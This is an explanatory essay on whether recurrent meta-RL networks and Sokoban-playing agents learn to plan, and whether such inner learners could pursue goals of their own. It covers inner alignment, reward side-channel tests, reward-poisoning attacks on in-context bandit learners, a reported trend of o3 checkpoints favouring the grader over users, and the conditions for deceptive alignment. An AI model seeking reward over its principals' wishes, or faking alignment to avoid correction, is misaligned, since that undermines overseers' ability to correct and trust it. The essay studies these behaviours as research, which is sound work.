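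Suppose the agent chooses a1, lands in S3 by the rare transition, and gets a reward. A simple habitual agent strengthens whatever action came before the reward, so it repeats a1. A planner infers that S3 is probably the better state and that a2 is the usual way to reach it, so it switches to a2. If the rare transition brings no reward, the habitual agent switches to a2 and the planner repeats a1.

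| Last transition | Reward? | Simple habit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Yes | Stay | Stay |
| Common | No | Switch | Switch |
| Rare | Yes | Stay | Switch |
| Rare | No | Switch | Stay |

The two strategies choose differently only after rare transitions, and the planner's choices earn more. After one round, the planner has identified the better state with probability 0.9, so its expected reward on the second round is (0.9 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.66, compared with 0.58 for the habit.

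The original version of the task did not reward planning in this way. Its transitions were less reliable, and its payoffs drifted between 0.25 and 0.75. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated both strategies on it and found that planning won 55.7% of rounds and habit 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), which Wang and colleagues drew on for their version, also found no advantage for planning in the original.

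Wang and colleagues' network repeated or changed its choices in the same pattern as the planner. As in the bandit tasks, it needed the reward input to do better than chance. The outer loop used a model-free algorithm, which adjusts behaviour from rewards without learning to predict what each action leads to. But the trained network's choices took the transition probabilities into account, so the inner learner differed from the outer loop.

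### A habit that looks like planning

A more sophisticated habit makes the same choices. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that uses how one round ended as a cue for the next. It learns four separate responses by ordinary model-free learning. In the notation of the 2016 task, these are a1 after a reward in S2, a2 after a reward in S3, a2 after no reward in S2, and a1 after no reward in S3. The agent never predicts where an action will lead, but it still switches after a rewarded rare transition. For example, if a1 leads to S3 and a reward, it chooses a2 next because it has learned to choose a2 after a reward in S3.

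Akam and colleagues also simulated a "latent-state" agent, which keeps a running belief about which second state is better and has a fixed action for each possibility. It earned about as much as the planner. Looking at the effect of several past rounds was enough to distinguish the planner from the agent that used cues, because only the latest round affected the cue-using agent's choices. This method didn't work for the latent-state agent, because the influence of older results on its choices faded gradually, much as it did for the planner. The researchers could tell these two apart only by fitting a full model of each strategy to the choices.

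The 2016 version suits the latent-state strategy especially well. A reward in S2 or a missing reward in S3 multiplies by nine the odds that S2 is the better state. The other two results divide those odds by nine. An agent can therefore start a tally at zero, add one for either of the first two results and subtract one for either of the others. It should choose a1 when the tally is positive and a2 when it is negative. This rule is Bayes-optimal because both second states are equally informative, so exploring has no extra value. Any network that learned the task perfectly would show the planning pattern, whether it looked ahead or only kept a tally.

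Wang and colleagues raised this objection themselves. They cited Akam and colleagues and wrote of the simpler explanation, "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates". They thought more varied tasks might produce something closer to real planning. As evidence, they cited a 2007 study by Ilin and colleagues in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes approximated dynamic programming, a method that computes the value of each position from the values of its neighbours.

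A later version of the task makes the shortcut harder to use. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the transition probabilities occasionally reverse, so that the common transition becomes the rare one. A reward in S3 therefore doesn't always favor the same next choice, but a planner can still do well by updating its predictions.

This would be a better test for a meta-RL network, but it wouldn't be decisive. A network trained with reversals could learn a fixed response for each case, as with the changed penalty in the Tiger game. A network trained without them might fail even if it planned, because its weights would encode the old transition probabilities.

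### From averaging over tasks to planning

There is also a theoretical argument that larger meta-RL agents will learn to plan, which Lee Sharkey made in the 2023 essay from Conjecture. It starts from Ortega's formula, in which the ideal policy averages the best actions for all possible tasks, weighted by how probable each task is.

When there are many possible tasks, an agent can't compute the average over all of them. A common approximation is to average over a few random samples. The agent would pick a few of the most likely tasks, given what it has seen, and work out the best action for each, which usually requires predicting what different actions would lead to. It would then choose the action that does best across the sampled tasks, giving more weight to the more likely ones. Sharkey points out that these steps resemble a planning algorithm.

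However, the formula specifies only the answer, not how a network computes it. Sharkey calls the argument a weak indication and acknowledges that a network might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole average at once. The two-step task, for example, has only two possible versions, each with a fixed best action, so a network can compute the average from the tally alone. Sampling and prediction would be useful if there were too many tasks to cover with stored responses and the best action in each were hard to find. The argument therefore gives a reason to look for planning in agents trained on difficult, varied problems, but much less reason to expect it in a bandit network.

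Sharkey also cited behavioural signs of planning in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, and wanted researchers to look inside similar agents for the algorithm that produces this behaviour. Several groups have since done so.

### Agents that play Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the level impossible to finish. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an open area of at most 8 by 8 squares. A program generates the levels, and there are far too many possible layouts to memorise.

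In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on these levels by model-free reinforcement learning. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has no component designed to generate or compare plans. It is an LSTM whose hidden state is laid out like the board, with a set of activations for each square. The network updates each square's activations from those of nearby squares, using the same weights everywhere. The version that most later researchers studied has three layers and runs through them three times before every move.

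After a billion steps of training, the DRC agent solved 99% of new levels in the easiest set, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in procedure for imagining the future. The DRC's performance fell by only 3.5% when the number of boxes rose from the four it had trained on to seven.

Guez and colleagues then gave the trained agents up to ten extra steps at the start of each level, during which their actions had no effect. The board stayed the same, so the agents received no new information. The DRC solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. An ordinary LSTM, whose hidden state isn't arranged as a grid, did not improve.

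"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" defines planning by behaviour: an agent plans if it generalises, learns efficiently and makes use of extra computation time. The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent meets that standard. But an agent might also benefit from extra time because its heuristics take several passes to settle, so the result did not establish how the DRC works internally.

### Finding a plan and changing it

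Bush and colleagues looked for the plan one square at a time. For each square, they asked in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Each question has five possible answers, the four directions and "never", and the correct one is known once the agent has finished the level.

They then trained linear probes to predict these answers from the network's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Each probe used only one layer's 32 activations for the square and had 160 weights, so it had little ability to solve the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar probes given the board instead of the activations. Adding the activations for neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores each part of its plan at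 the square it concerns.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several grew at the same time. In some levels, a direct route appeared first but turned out to be blocked, and a longer one replaced it.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. They designed levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one, and without intervention it took the short one. They then added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" on the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the direction of the long route at its start. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

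Redirecting the agent's own path worked in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for patterns from untrained probes. Redirecting a box was harder, with success rates of 56%, 73% and 81% in the three layers, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for untrained probes. The altered activations changed the agent's course over many moves, as we would expect if they were part of a plan.

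Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar study in 2024 on much harder levels. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Changing its prediction changed the direction of the push in 49% of cases. Many of the failures were attempts to make the agent push a box somewhere it would get stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. When they forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped intervening, it usually formed and followed a better one.

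### Extra time and pacing

Bush and colleagues also used these probes to follow the agent's plan during extra thinking time. They held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 additional passes through its layers, and the plan they read from its activations became steadily more accurate. Among copies of the agent saved at intervals early in training, those that represented plans more clearly tended to gain more from extra time.

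In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, six extra steps of computation raised the agent's success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the agent had been pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early. With more time, it found a plan for the whole level before making a move it couldn't undo.

The agent had also learned to give itself more time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step lowered its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans were worse than usual when a circle began, and improved about 60% faster during circles than during other steps. Making the agent think for six steps before its first move removed about three quarters of the early circles. When they instead made it stand still for as many steps as a circle would have taken, in at least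 60% of levels its next 30 or more moves were the same as those it had made after circling, which suggests that the circles were useful mainly because they delayed the next push.

By this point there was strong evidence that the agent formed plans, but weaker evidence that it searched. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a value attached to each competing plan. The agent also took no longer on levels that require more work from A*, a standard search algorithm. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent used heuristics to improve a single plan rather than choosing among several.

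### How the network builds a route

A year later, many of the same researchers revised that conclusion in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which studied the weights of the same network. They found that they no longer needed probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will later move from there in a particular direction. Wiping the stored contents of these channels at each step reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

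The weights that connect these channels build the plan in stages:

1. The weights that read the board activate a few squares beside each box and each target.
2. Other weights extend these short segments square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour straight lines, but weaker connections allow turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension weights carry these back along the route and erase it, so that another route can take over.
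4. Where two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, each direction suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

The final stage, which the 2024 study had failed to find, is the choice between alternatives. To test it, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for one box. Both routes appeared in the activations at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four more networks they had trained independently.

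They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and that such agents therefore exist. The case is good but depends on how strictly we read the definition. The network generates alternative routes, tests them against the walls and keeps one. Its extension weights also encode where each move leads, which is a simple form of prediction. But it doesn't appear to calculate how much reward each route would bring. The agent loses 0.1 reward for every step in training, yet the activations along a route do not reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target first.

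The DRC's lack of an explicit score for path length is a weak reason to deny that it searches. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, spreads outward one step at a time and stops when it reaches the goal. It finds the shortest path without ever comparing the lengths of finished paths. If that counts as search, it is hard to exclude the DRC's method. Someone who requires an optimizer to rank its options by an explicit objective could still call the DRC's method a very effective system of heuristics.

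### How far this applies to the 2016 networks

The DRC sees the whole Sokoban board, and the rules are the same in every level, so it has no hidden fact to infer from its rewards. It uses its hidden state mainly to continue working on a problem already in view, whereas the bandit networks of Duan and Wang used theirs to remember the results of earlier choices.

The DRC's design also makes planning easier to learn. Its hidden state is a map of the board, and a rule for extending a route by one square works on every square. The DRC has about 1.29 million weights, over a hundred times as many as the recurrent part of the 48-unit bandit network, and it makes three passes before each move. The ordinary LSTM, which gained nothing from extra time in Guez and colleagues' test, is much closer to the 2016 networks.

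Repeated passes are not essential. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents that ran through their layers only once per move, as the 2016 networks did. Agents that carried a hidden state between moves did best with two to four layers, while agents without one kept improving with more layers. They also used Bush and colleagues' probes to compare a two-layer agent with a four-layer one. The four-layer agent had a more complete plan at the start, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves and performed almost as well. A network can therefore spread its planning over many steps by storing an unfinished plan in its hidden state. These agents still had hidden states laid out like the board.

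Together, the Sokoban studies show that a recurrent network with no built-in planning procedure can learn to plan from reward alone. This removes one reason to doubt that the 2016 networks could have planned, but it is little evidence that they did. An agent that doesn't think ahead does poorly at Sokoban, whereas an agent can solve the two-step task with a tally and a fixed rule. Among the 2016 agents, those in the RL² mazes had the most to gain from planning a route, but we can't tell from the number of steps they took whether they planned one.

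The Sokoban methods could settle the question for a bandit network, but a probe alone would not be enough. Even if a probe could read from the hidden state which arm the network would pull next after a win and which after a loss, it could do the same for a network that only tallied results and applied a fixed rule, because the tally and the rule together determine every later choice. An informative test would change the represented future choice while leaving the tally as it was. If this changed which arm the network pulled now, its current choice would depend on its expected later ones, as in planning.

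## Whether the inner learner could have a goal of its own

Inner alignment is a problem only if a trained network can pursue something other than the base objective. A bandit network could plan every pull without creating this problem, as long as it planned for exactly the reward that the outer loop trained it to maximize. In recurrent meta-RL, it is hard to tell what a network pursues because the network receives its reward as an input.

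During training, Wang and colleagues fed each reward to the network as part of its next input and also to the outer loop, which used it to adjust the weights. The base objective concerns only the outer loop's copy. Because the two copies always match in training, a network could earn a high score in at least three ways. It could pursue a high reward input, choosing whatever it expects to produce one. It could use the reward input as evidence about which arm is good, and aim for good arms. Or it could apply a fixed rule to its memory without pursuing anything that deserves to be called a goal.

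In training, a network that pursued the reward signal would make the same choices as one that only used it as evidence. In the recursion for the best bandit policy, a reward counts both as an amount to collect and as evidence that changes the agent's belief. By the time a reward reaches the network's input, the network has already collected it, so the input is useful only as evidence about later rewards. A network that pursued the signal would also use the input this way, as evidence about the signal's future values.

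One commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, the post that started the 2020 debate, argued that the policy receives reward as just another component of the state. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents? (2021)* supports the idea that rewards serve as evidence, since its experiments indicate that the agents' hidden states act as beliefs about the task. But an agent that pursued the reward signal would also need those beliefs.

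Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a base objective can get into a mesa-optimizer. In internalization, the outer loop trains it into the weights as the network's own objective. In modeling, information about the base objective comes in through the inputs and becomes part of the network's model of the world. The network's own objective might then refer to that information or be something else entirely. Modeling is an obvious possibility for a network that receives its reward at every step.

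### Taking the reward away

When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, the bandit networks scored at chance, although they still received their last action and the current step number. With payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1, choosing at chance earns on average 40 fewer rewards over 100 pulls than always choosing the better arm.

The control shows that learning within a lifetime depended on this input, and that no other input indicated which arm was better. It provides almost no evidence about goals, because every possible policy averages 0.5 per pull once the input is removed. Either arm is equally likely to be the better one, and the remaining inputs don't depend on which it is. A network with the base objective written into its weights would therefore score the same as one that pursued the signal itself.

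Removing the reward is more informative when the network can infer what is good in another way. *What is inner alignment?*, an essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, defines inner misalignment in such a setting. The network never receives its reward, in training or afterwards, but the outer loop still scores each lifetime by total reward. In the essay's bandit example, each pull returns a list of numbers o, and the hidden reward is r = f(o) for some fixed function f. The network has to learn an approximation of f to do well. It is misaligned if the reward function it implicitly represents doesn't match the desired one at test time.

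Suppose each pull of an arm returns two numbers that were always equal in training, and the reward is the first number. A network could have learned to choose arms by the second number. If arm A returns (0.2, 0.9) in a test and arm B returns (0.8, 0.1), this network will explore both, settle on A and earn 0.2 per pull instead of 0.8. It can still learn which arm has the higher second number, but that arm no longer gives the higher reward.

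Such a proxy would have been less useful to the 2016 networks. Hubinger and colleagues argue that proxies are most useful when the base objective is hard to infer from the inputs. Early humans could not observe their genes, for example, so they evolved desires for things like food and company instead. A bandit network receives its reward as a number after every pull, and the outer loop scores that same reward. A proxy such as the target's colour is more useful to a maze agent that gets its reward only on reaching the target, because the agent can see the colour before any reward arrives.

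### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

Either a wrong goal or wrong beliefs should make a network do badly in some situations outside its training. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained on linked bandit arms, for instance, did worse on independent arms, probably because they still treated the arms as linked.

For example, suppose an agent trained on the linked family, with payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1 in unknown order, pulls the left arm and loses. As calculated earlier, the right arm's expected payoff is then 0.82. In a test with independent arms, the left and right arms might have payoffs of 0.4 and 0.1. After a loss on the left, the agent would still value the right arm at 0.82, over eight times its true payoff. An agent trained on independent arms would have left its estimate for the right arm at 0.5, because a loss on one independent arm gives no information about the other.

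The mistake also persists. The best policy for the linked arms is to keep a tally and pull whichever arm is ahead. A win on the left or a loss on the right adds one point for the left arm, and the opposite results add one point for the right arm. On the test arms, each left pull moves the tally towards the right by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, and each right pull moves it towards the left by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. These movements must balance in the long run, so the agent pulls the left arm four times for every pull of the right arm. Its average reward is 0.34 per pull, compared with 0.4 for always pulling the left arm.

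Each of these choices is best given the agent's beliefs, and the agent aims for reward throughout. Its belief is wrong because its weights encode a prior in which exactly one arm is good. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this, noting that training can put information about the base objective into a network's prior over tasks without making it part of the mesa-objective.

An agent with a wrong goal could correctly estimate that the right-hand arm gives an average reward of only 0.1 and still choose it. Suppose that a lamp always lit up above the better arm during training, and the network learned to pursue lit arms as its goal. If the researchers then put the lamp above the worse arm, the network would keep choosing that arm even after many unrewarded pulls had shown that it was worse.

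A mistake that survives plenty of evidence may come from a fixed belief rather than a goal, and the two can be hard to tell apart from behavior alone. The linked agent, for example, cannot learn that both arms are poor, however many times it loses, because its prior gives that possibility a probability of zero.

The networks' second output, which predicts future reward, could help distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal. After a loss on the left arm, a network with the mistaken belief should predict too much reward from the right arm. If a network kept pulling an arm from which it predicted little reward, a mistaken belief would be a poor explanation. This would not be conclusive, since the part of the network that chooses actions need not use the prediction.

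### Several goals can fit the same choices

Perfect performance on the linked arms is consistent with more than one goal. A network's expected total reward over n pulls is 0.1n plus 0.8 times the expected number of pulls on the better arm. The goals of collecting reward and of pulling the better arm as often as possible therefore rank all policies in the same order, so no behaviour in these tasks could show which goal the network has.

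The two goals conflict in other bandits. Suppose one pull remains and the left arm is known to pay 0.5. The right arm pays 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.4 with probability 0.6, for an expected payoff of 0.6. An agent whose goal is reward should choose the right arm, while one whose goal is to pull the better arm should choose the left, which is better 60% of the time. But a network trained on linked arms would have the wrong beliefs about this bandit, which lies outside the linked family, so its choice would be hard to interpret. Any test that is unfamiliar enough to separate two goals can easily mislead the network about the facts as well.

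Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar problem with a button and a lamp. In training, only the button lights the lamp, and it always does so ten seconds after being pressed. The reward depends on the lamp. One agent maximizes button presses and another maximizes lamplight, so both press the button as often as they can. The ten-second delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, so the training data contain enough information to tell the two objectives apart. But the outer loop selects agents by their behavior, so it has no basis for favoring either one.

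### A test that falsifies the reward

In September 2019, Hubinger proposed a more direct test under the heading "Reward side-channels" in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. The experimenter would train an agent by reinforcement learning with its previous reward as part of its observation, then alter the observed reward at test time. The experimenter would measure how much the agent continues to optimize the original reward and how much it switches to the altered one. Hubinger recommends an LSTM or a transformer so that the agent can keep track of its rewards over several steps. For comparison, other agents would receive no reward information, or would see in advance the reward that each action would bring.

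In a comment below the post, Hubinger predicted that an agent that had purely internalized its objective would either keep optimizing the old reward or optimize neither reward very well. He expected an agent that relied purely on modeling to fail on the old reward and succeed on the new one.

The networks of 2016 already met the training half of this design, but we would learn nothing about them from the simplest version of the test. Suppose the left arm wins with probability 0.9 and the right arm with probability 0.1, and every win is reported as a loss and every loss as a win. The two probabilities then appear swapped, and the network receives the same kind of input as in an ordinary training lifetime where the right arm is better. It must therefore behave as it would in that lifetime, whatever it pursues, and a good network will settle on the right arm, which actually wins with probability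 0.1.

To separate the old reward from the new, the network needs another source of information, and in the mazes that Duan and colleagues used, the agent can see the red target. Researchers could send the reward signal of 1 only at a different spot, such as a blue pillar, and send nothing special at the target. After finding both, an agent that had internalized the goal of reaching the target would keep returning to it, while an agent that followed the signal would go back to the pillar.

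Even an agent that went back to the pillar might only be treating the reward reading as better evidence than the target's colour about where the true reward is, rather than pursuing the signal for its own sake. Researchers could tell these apart only if the agent had some way of knowing that a reading was false. They could mark some readings as false during training while the outer loop went on scoring the true reward. But the network would then learn to disregard the marked readings, so the experiment would create the distinction it was supposed to detect. If the network had never received a false reading, training would not have favoured one copy of the reward over the other, and there may be no fact about which copy the network pursues.

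A commenter on the 2019 post suggested reserving the term "reward-maximizer" for agents that actually pursue reward, and guessed that an agent was less likely to become one if it had no direct access to its rewards in training. Hubinger agreed that reinforcement learning need not produce an agent that tries to maximize its reward. By the commenter's reasoning, RL² networks are more likely than most to become reward-maximizers because they receive reward as an input, but that access alone doesn't make reward their goal.

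### What researchers found when they falsified rewards

No published study seems to have run Hubinger's test on an RL² network. Leike mentions Hubinger's suggestions in his essay but did not know whether anyone had followed up on them, and the survey *Large Language Model Alignment (2023)* still lists reward side-channels as a proposal. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to study corrupted rewards in meta-RL. They were studying security, but their experiment is the closest to the one Hubinger described.

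They used a transformer that had learned by supervision to name the best arm from a record of earlier pulls and rewards. Each bandit had five arms with average payoffs between 0 and 1, and each lifetime lasted 500 pulls. An attacker altered the observed reward on 40% of pulls by adding a fixed amount for each arm, which it had chosen to make the learner earn as little true reward as possible. Sasnauskas and colleagues measured regret in true rewards:

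| Learner | No attack | Attack aimed at that learner |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| Transformer, also trained under attack | 13.0 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 |

Random choice would have a regret of about 167, so the ordinary transformer still learned something under attack, but the false rewards often led it to the wrong arms. Training under attack removed most of the damage. The correct answer in that training was always the arm with the highest true payoff, whatever rewards the network observed, so it learned to treat those rewards as evidence that might be false. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that it could do this partly by discounting results that its prior made implausible, such as a reading of 3 when no arm averages more than 1.

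The same kind of input can thus play different roles depending on how a network was trained. The new role was also narrow. In another comparison, a network trained against fixed attacks had a regret of 22.8 against a fixed attack but 88.1 against an attacker that adapted to its choices. Like the networks trained on linked arms, it did badly when a pattern from its training no longer held.

Language models can respond to false rewards very differently. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of their earlier attempts at a task, each with its score, and asked them to try again. Scores could be correct, reversed, random or missing. On two sets of programming problems and a simulated science environment, the model they followed over repeated attempts improved nearly as much with reversed scores as with correct ones. When they kept the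 earlier attempts the same and varied only the scores, improvement depended on correct scores in 14 of 360 combinations of problem and model. In another 133, random or reversed scores worked at least as well, and in the remaining 213 the model did not improve.

So these models mostly copied their earlier attempts, and neither pursued the score nor learned much from it. On programming problems, showing one model its earlier attempts without any scores raised the share of its answers that matched one of those attempts from 16.3% to 34.3%. Their behavior isn't evidence about the bandit networks, which could do no better than chance without their rewards. But it shows that a system can receive rewards and improve with its weights frozen while barely using the rewards.

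Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to deal with the ambiguity between pursuing a signal and using it as evidence. They trained a language model further on invented articles and textbooks to change what it believed about its grader, the system that scores its answers. They recognised that one such belief would prove little, because a model that came to believe that graders reward a certain coding style might adopt the style because it inferred that users wanted it too.

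They therefore tested whether the model followed the grader or another authority, such as the user or the developer. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards one coding style and the other authority prefers the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The difference between the copies measured how much the model followed the grader over the other authority. In versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, this difference tended to grow as training went on. It changed little in comparisons between authorities that didn't include the grader.

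*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar trend, in which a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning continued. This contrast works because a language model can represent the grader's preferences separately from the user's, whereas a bandit network has only a single reward number to work from. Even with language models, the method doesn't distinguish between valuing the grader's approval for its own sake and valuing it as a means to something else, because Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

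### Why these networks could not have been deceptive

The most worrying possibility in the 2019 paper is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer with a different objective performs well in training so that the outer loop will not change its objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that runs five times in a small grid. The outer loop rewards it for reaching corner A and can change it only after the first two runs. The agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, the outer loop corrects it and it reaches B only once, but if it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B on the other three.

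This strategy requires an agent that has an objective extending across weight updates, has some model of the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and expects the threat of modification to end.

The bandit networks had no apparent reason to develop an objective that extended beyond a lifetime, because nothing they did or remembered carried over to the next task. An RL² network can give up reward in one attempt for more in a later one, but both attempts belong to the same lifetime. Hubinger's 2019 list includes a test for longer-term objectives, in which the experimenter gives an agent a way to increase its reward in the next episode and checks whether the agent uses it. The 2016 bandit tasks gave the networks no such opportunity.

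The reward input comes closer to meeting the second condition than the others, because it gives the network the quantity that the outer loop scores. But nothing in the inputs indicates that an outer loop exists or that it changes the weights. Knowing this would not have helped a network get more reward from a bandit, so training would not have favored networks that knew it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an advanced mesa-optimizer might work it out by asking why it faces the tasks it does, or why it seems so well designed for them, but this seems unlikely for a network with 48 hidden units.

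As for the third condition, a bandit network gets the same kinds of input in a lifetime with frozen weights as in a lifetime during training, so it has no sign that modification has stopped. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a deceptive agent wouldn't strictly need such a sign, because it could gamble by pursuing its own objective some of the time. It would still have to expect training to end and have an objective for which the end of training mattered.

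Simpler kinds of misalignment can occur without any of these conditions. A network only has to learn a proxy that always matched reward during training, as other small agents later did.

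## How practical the networks were, and whether findings carry over to transformers

The networks of 2016 had no apparent way to become deceptive, but researchers could still have used them to study simpler failures, such as learned proxies. A testbed is a simple system that researchers experiment on to learn about larger ones. A good one takes little compute to train and gives similar results each time. Researchers can vary its tasks, which have known best solutions, and can inspect and change the internals of the trained system. There must also be some reason to expect the findings to hold in other systems.

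### What the experiments cost

The smallest networks took very little compute to train. Wang and colleagues needed only 20,000 lifetimes of 100 pulls each for the two-armed bandits. Duan and colleagues used larger networks and many more steps.

| Task | Recurrent units | Steps in one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandits (Wang and colleagues) | 48 | 2 million |
| Bandits with 5 to 50 arms (Duan and colleagues) | 256 | Up to 250 million |
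| Mazes (Duan and colleagues) | 256 | Up to 250 million |
| Random decision processes (Duan and colleagues) | 256 | Up to 2.5 billion |

A step in a bandit is little more than a random draw, so even hundreds of millions of them are practical to run. A step in a maze takes more compute because the program also has to produce an image.

These figures leave out the search for good training settings. Wang and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of learning rate and discount, and reported the average of the best five. Each combination took 2 million pulls, so the search took about 200 million.

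Beck and colleagues point out that meta-learning in general needs far more data than ordinary learning, because it has to train a whole learning algorithm. It can also need a lot of computing. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, mention experiments that can take thousands of months on a TPU, one of Google's AI chips. They study learned rules for training other networks, and testing such a rule even once means training a network with it, whereas testing the inner learner in a bandit network takes 100 pulls.

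### How much the runs varied

Some of the 2016 results, including those in the mazes, were hard to repeat. On the Harlow task, 43% of runs with the stronger design and 26% with the simpler one fully succeeded. A researcher would therefore have to train six copies of the stronger design, or ten of the simpler one, to be 95% sure of getting at least one successful network.

Reporting the best runs is reasonable when the aim is to show that a method can work. Wang and colleagues also selected carefully on the bandits, choosing their best five networks on one half of the test lifetimes and measuring them on the other half. But anyone who wants to know how often training produces a certain kind of inner learner needs all the runs, including the failures. If two networks have the same design, tasks and settings, but only one learns to adapt, comparing their activations might also show what the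 other lacks.

Simple bandits gave steadier results, as Mikulik and colleagues found with their ten copies for each task.

### Known solutions and access to the network

Researchers can also compute solutions to bandit tasks. For two arms and 100 pulls, a computer can find the best choice for every combination of wins and losses by working backwards from the last pull. Researchers control these tasks completely, unlike the text that a language model learns from, so they can change a single regularity, such as the link between the two arms, and train again.

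A researcher can also record every activation at every step and change any of them. Understanding the activations is harder, and the clearest account of an inner mechanism so far comes from the Sokoban agents, which are much larger than the bandit networks.

The small networks therefore meet most of the requirements, at least on bandits, but findings about them may not apply to anything else.

### A harder task with a known solution

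Several of the same DeepMind researchers later criticised the tasks used to test meta-RL. In *Alchemy*, Wang, King and colleagues (2021) argued that a good set of tasks should be "accessible", so that researchers know the rules that generate the tasks and can compute an ideal player's score, and "interesting", with the kind of structure that makes real problems hard. They judged bandits accessible but too simple to be interesting, and popular video games interesting but not accessible.

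Researchers built Alchemy, a game for testing meta-reinforcement learning, to have a rich structure that can still be analysed precisely. The agent dips stones into potions that change the stones' size, colour or shape, and earns points for the stones it hands in. The game is divided into lifetimes of ten rounds, with three stones and twelve potions in each round. The potions' effects stay the same within a lifetime, but each new lifetime draws them from 167,424 possibilities. Some rules hold in every lifetime. For example, potion colours come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, so an agent that has seen what the red potion does can work out what the green one will do.

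The team tested two strong agents, one built on an LSTM and the other on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each trained for 20 billion steps. These are the average scores over 1,000 lifetimes:

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| LSTM agent | 140.2 |
| Transformer agent | 156.2 |
| Random potions until a stone reaches top value | 145.7 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |

The ideal observer keeps track of every set of rules that fits what it has seen and searches for the best actions in the current round. Both trained agents scored close to the random strategy, which remembers nothing about the potions. The transformer agent still scored only 155.4 on a version that listed the stones and potions, so the three-dimensional graphics were not the main obstacle.

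The researchers then looked for the cause in the transformer agent. Its actions revealed most of the hidden rules, but it used as many potions in the last round as in the first, so it was not using what it had found out. In the version without graphics, its score rose sharply when the researchers gave it a list of the rules still possible. It also came close to the ideal observer, without extra help during the test, when they trained it to predict how many stones and potions of each kind were present.

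The last result suggests that the agent could run a good inner learner but that training on reward alone did not produce one. Duan and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about 50-armed bandits, and Kuo and colleagues later found that learning to predict helped their agents in a similar way. In this respect, the bandit results carried over to a much richer task, though they were a poor guide to how often meta-RL would succeed.

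Other researchers got further by building in the planning themselves. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a transformer to learn how Alchemy works and combined it with tree search, a hand-written procedure that looks ahead through possible sequences of actions.

### Does a transformer need a hidden state?

The small networks may not cope with new tasks, and findings about them may not carry over to larger systems. Beck and colleagues warn that an RL² agent may not learn at all on tasks unlike those in its training. But even a network with such narrow abilities could teach us something about how larger systems learn. The main reason to doubt this is that most large language models are transformers and have no recurrent hidden state.

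A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, its attention layers combine information from all the earlier positions in its context, the stretch of earlier text that it can take in. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in its context while its weights stayed fixed. That year, people debated whether it was learning in the same sense as the recurrent networks.

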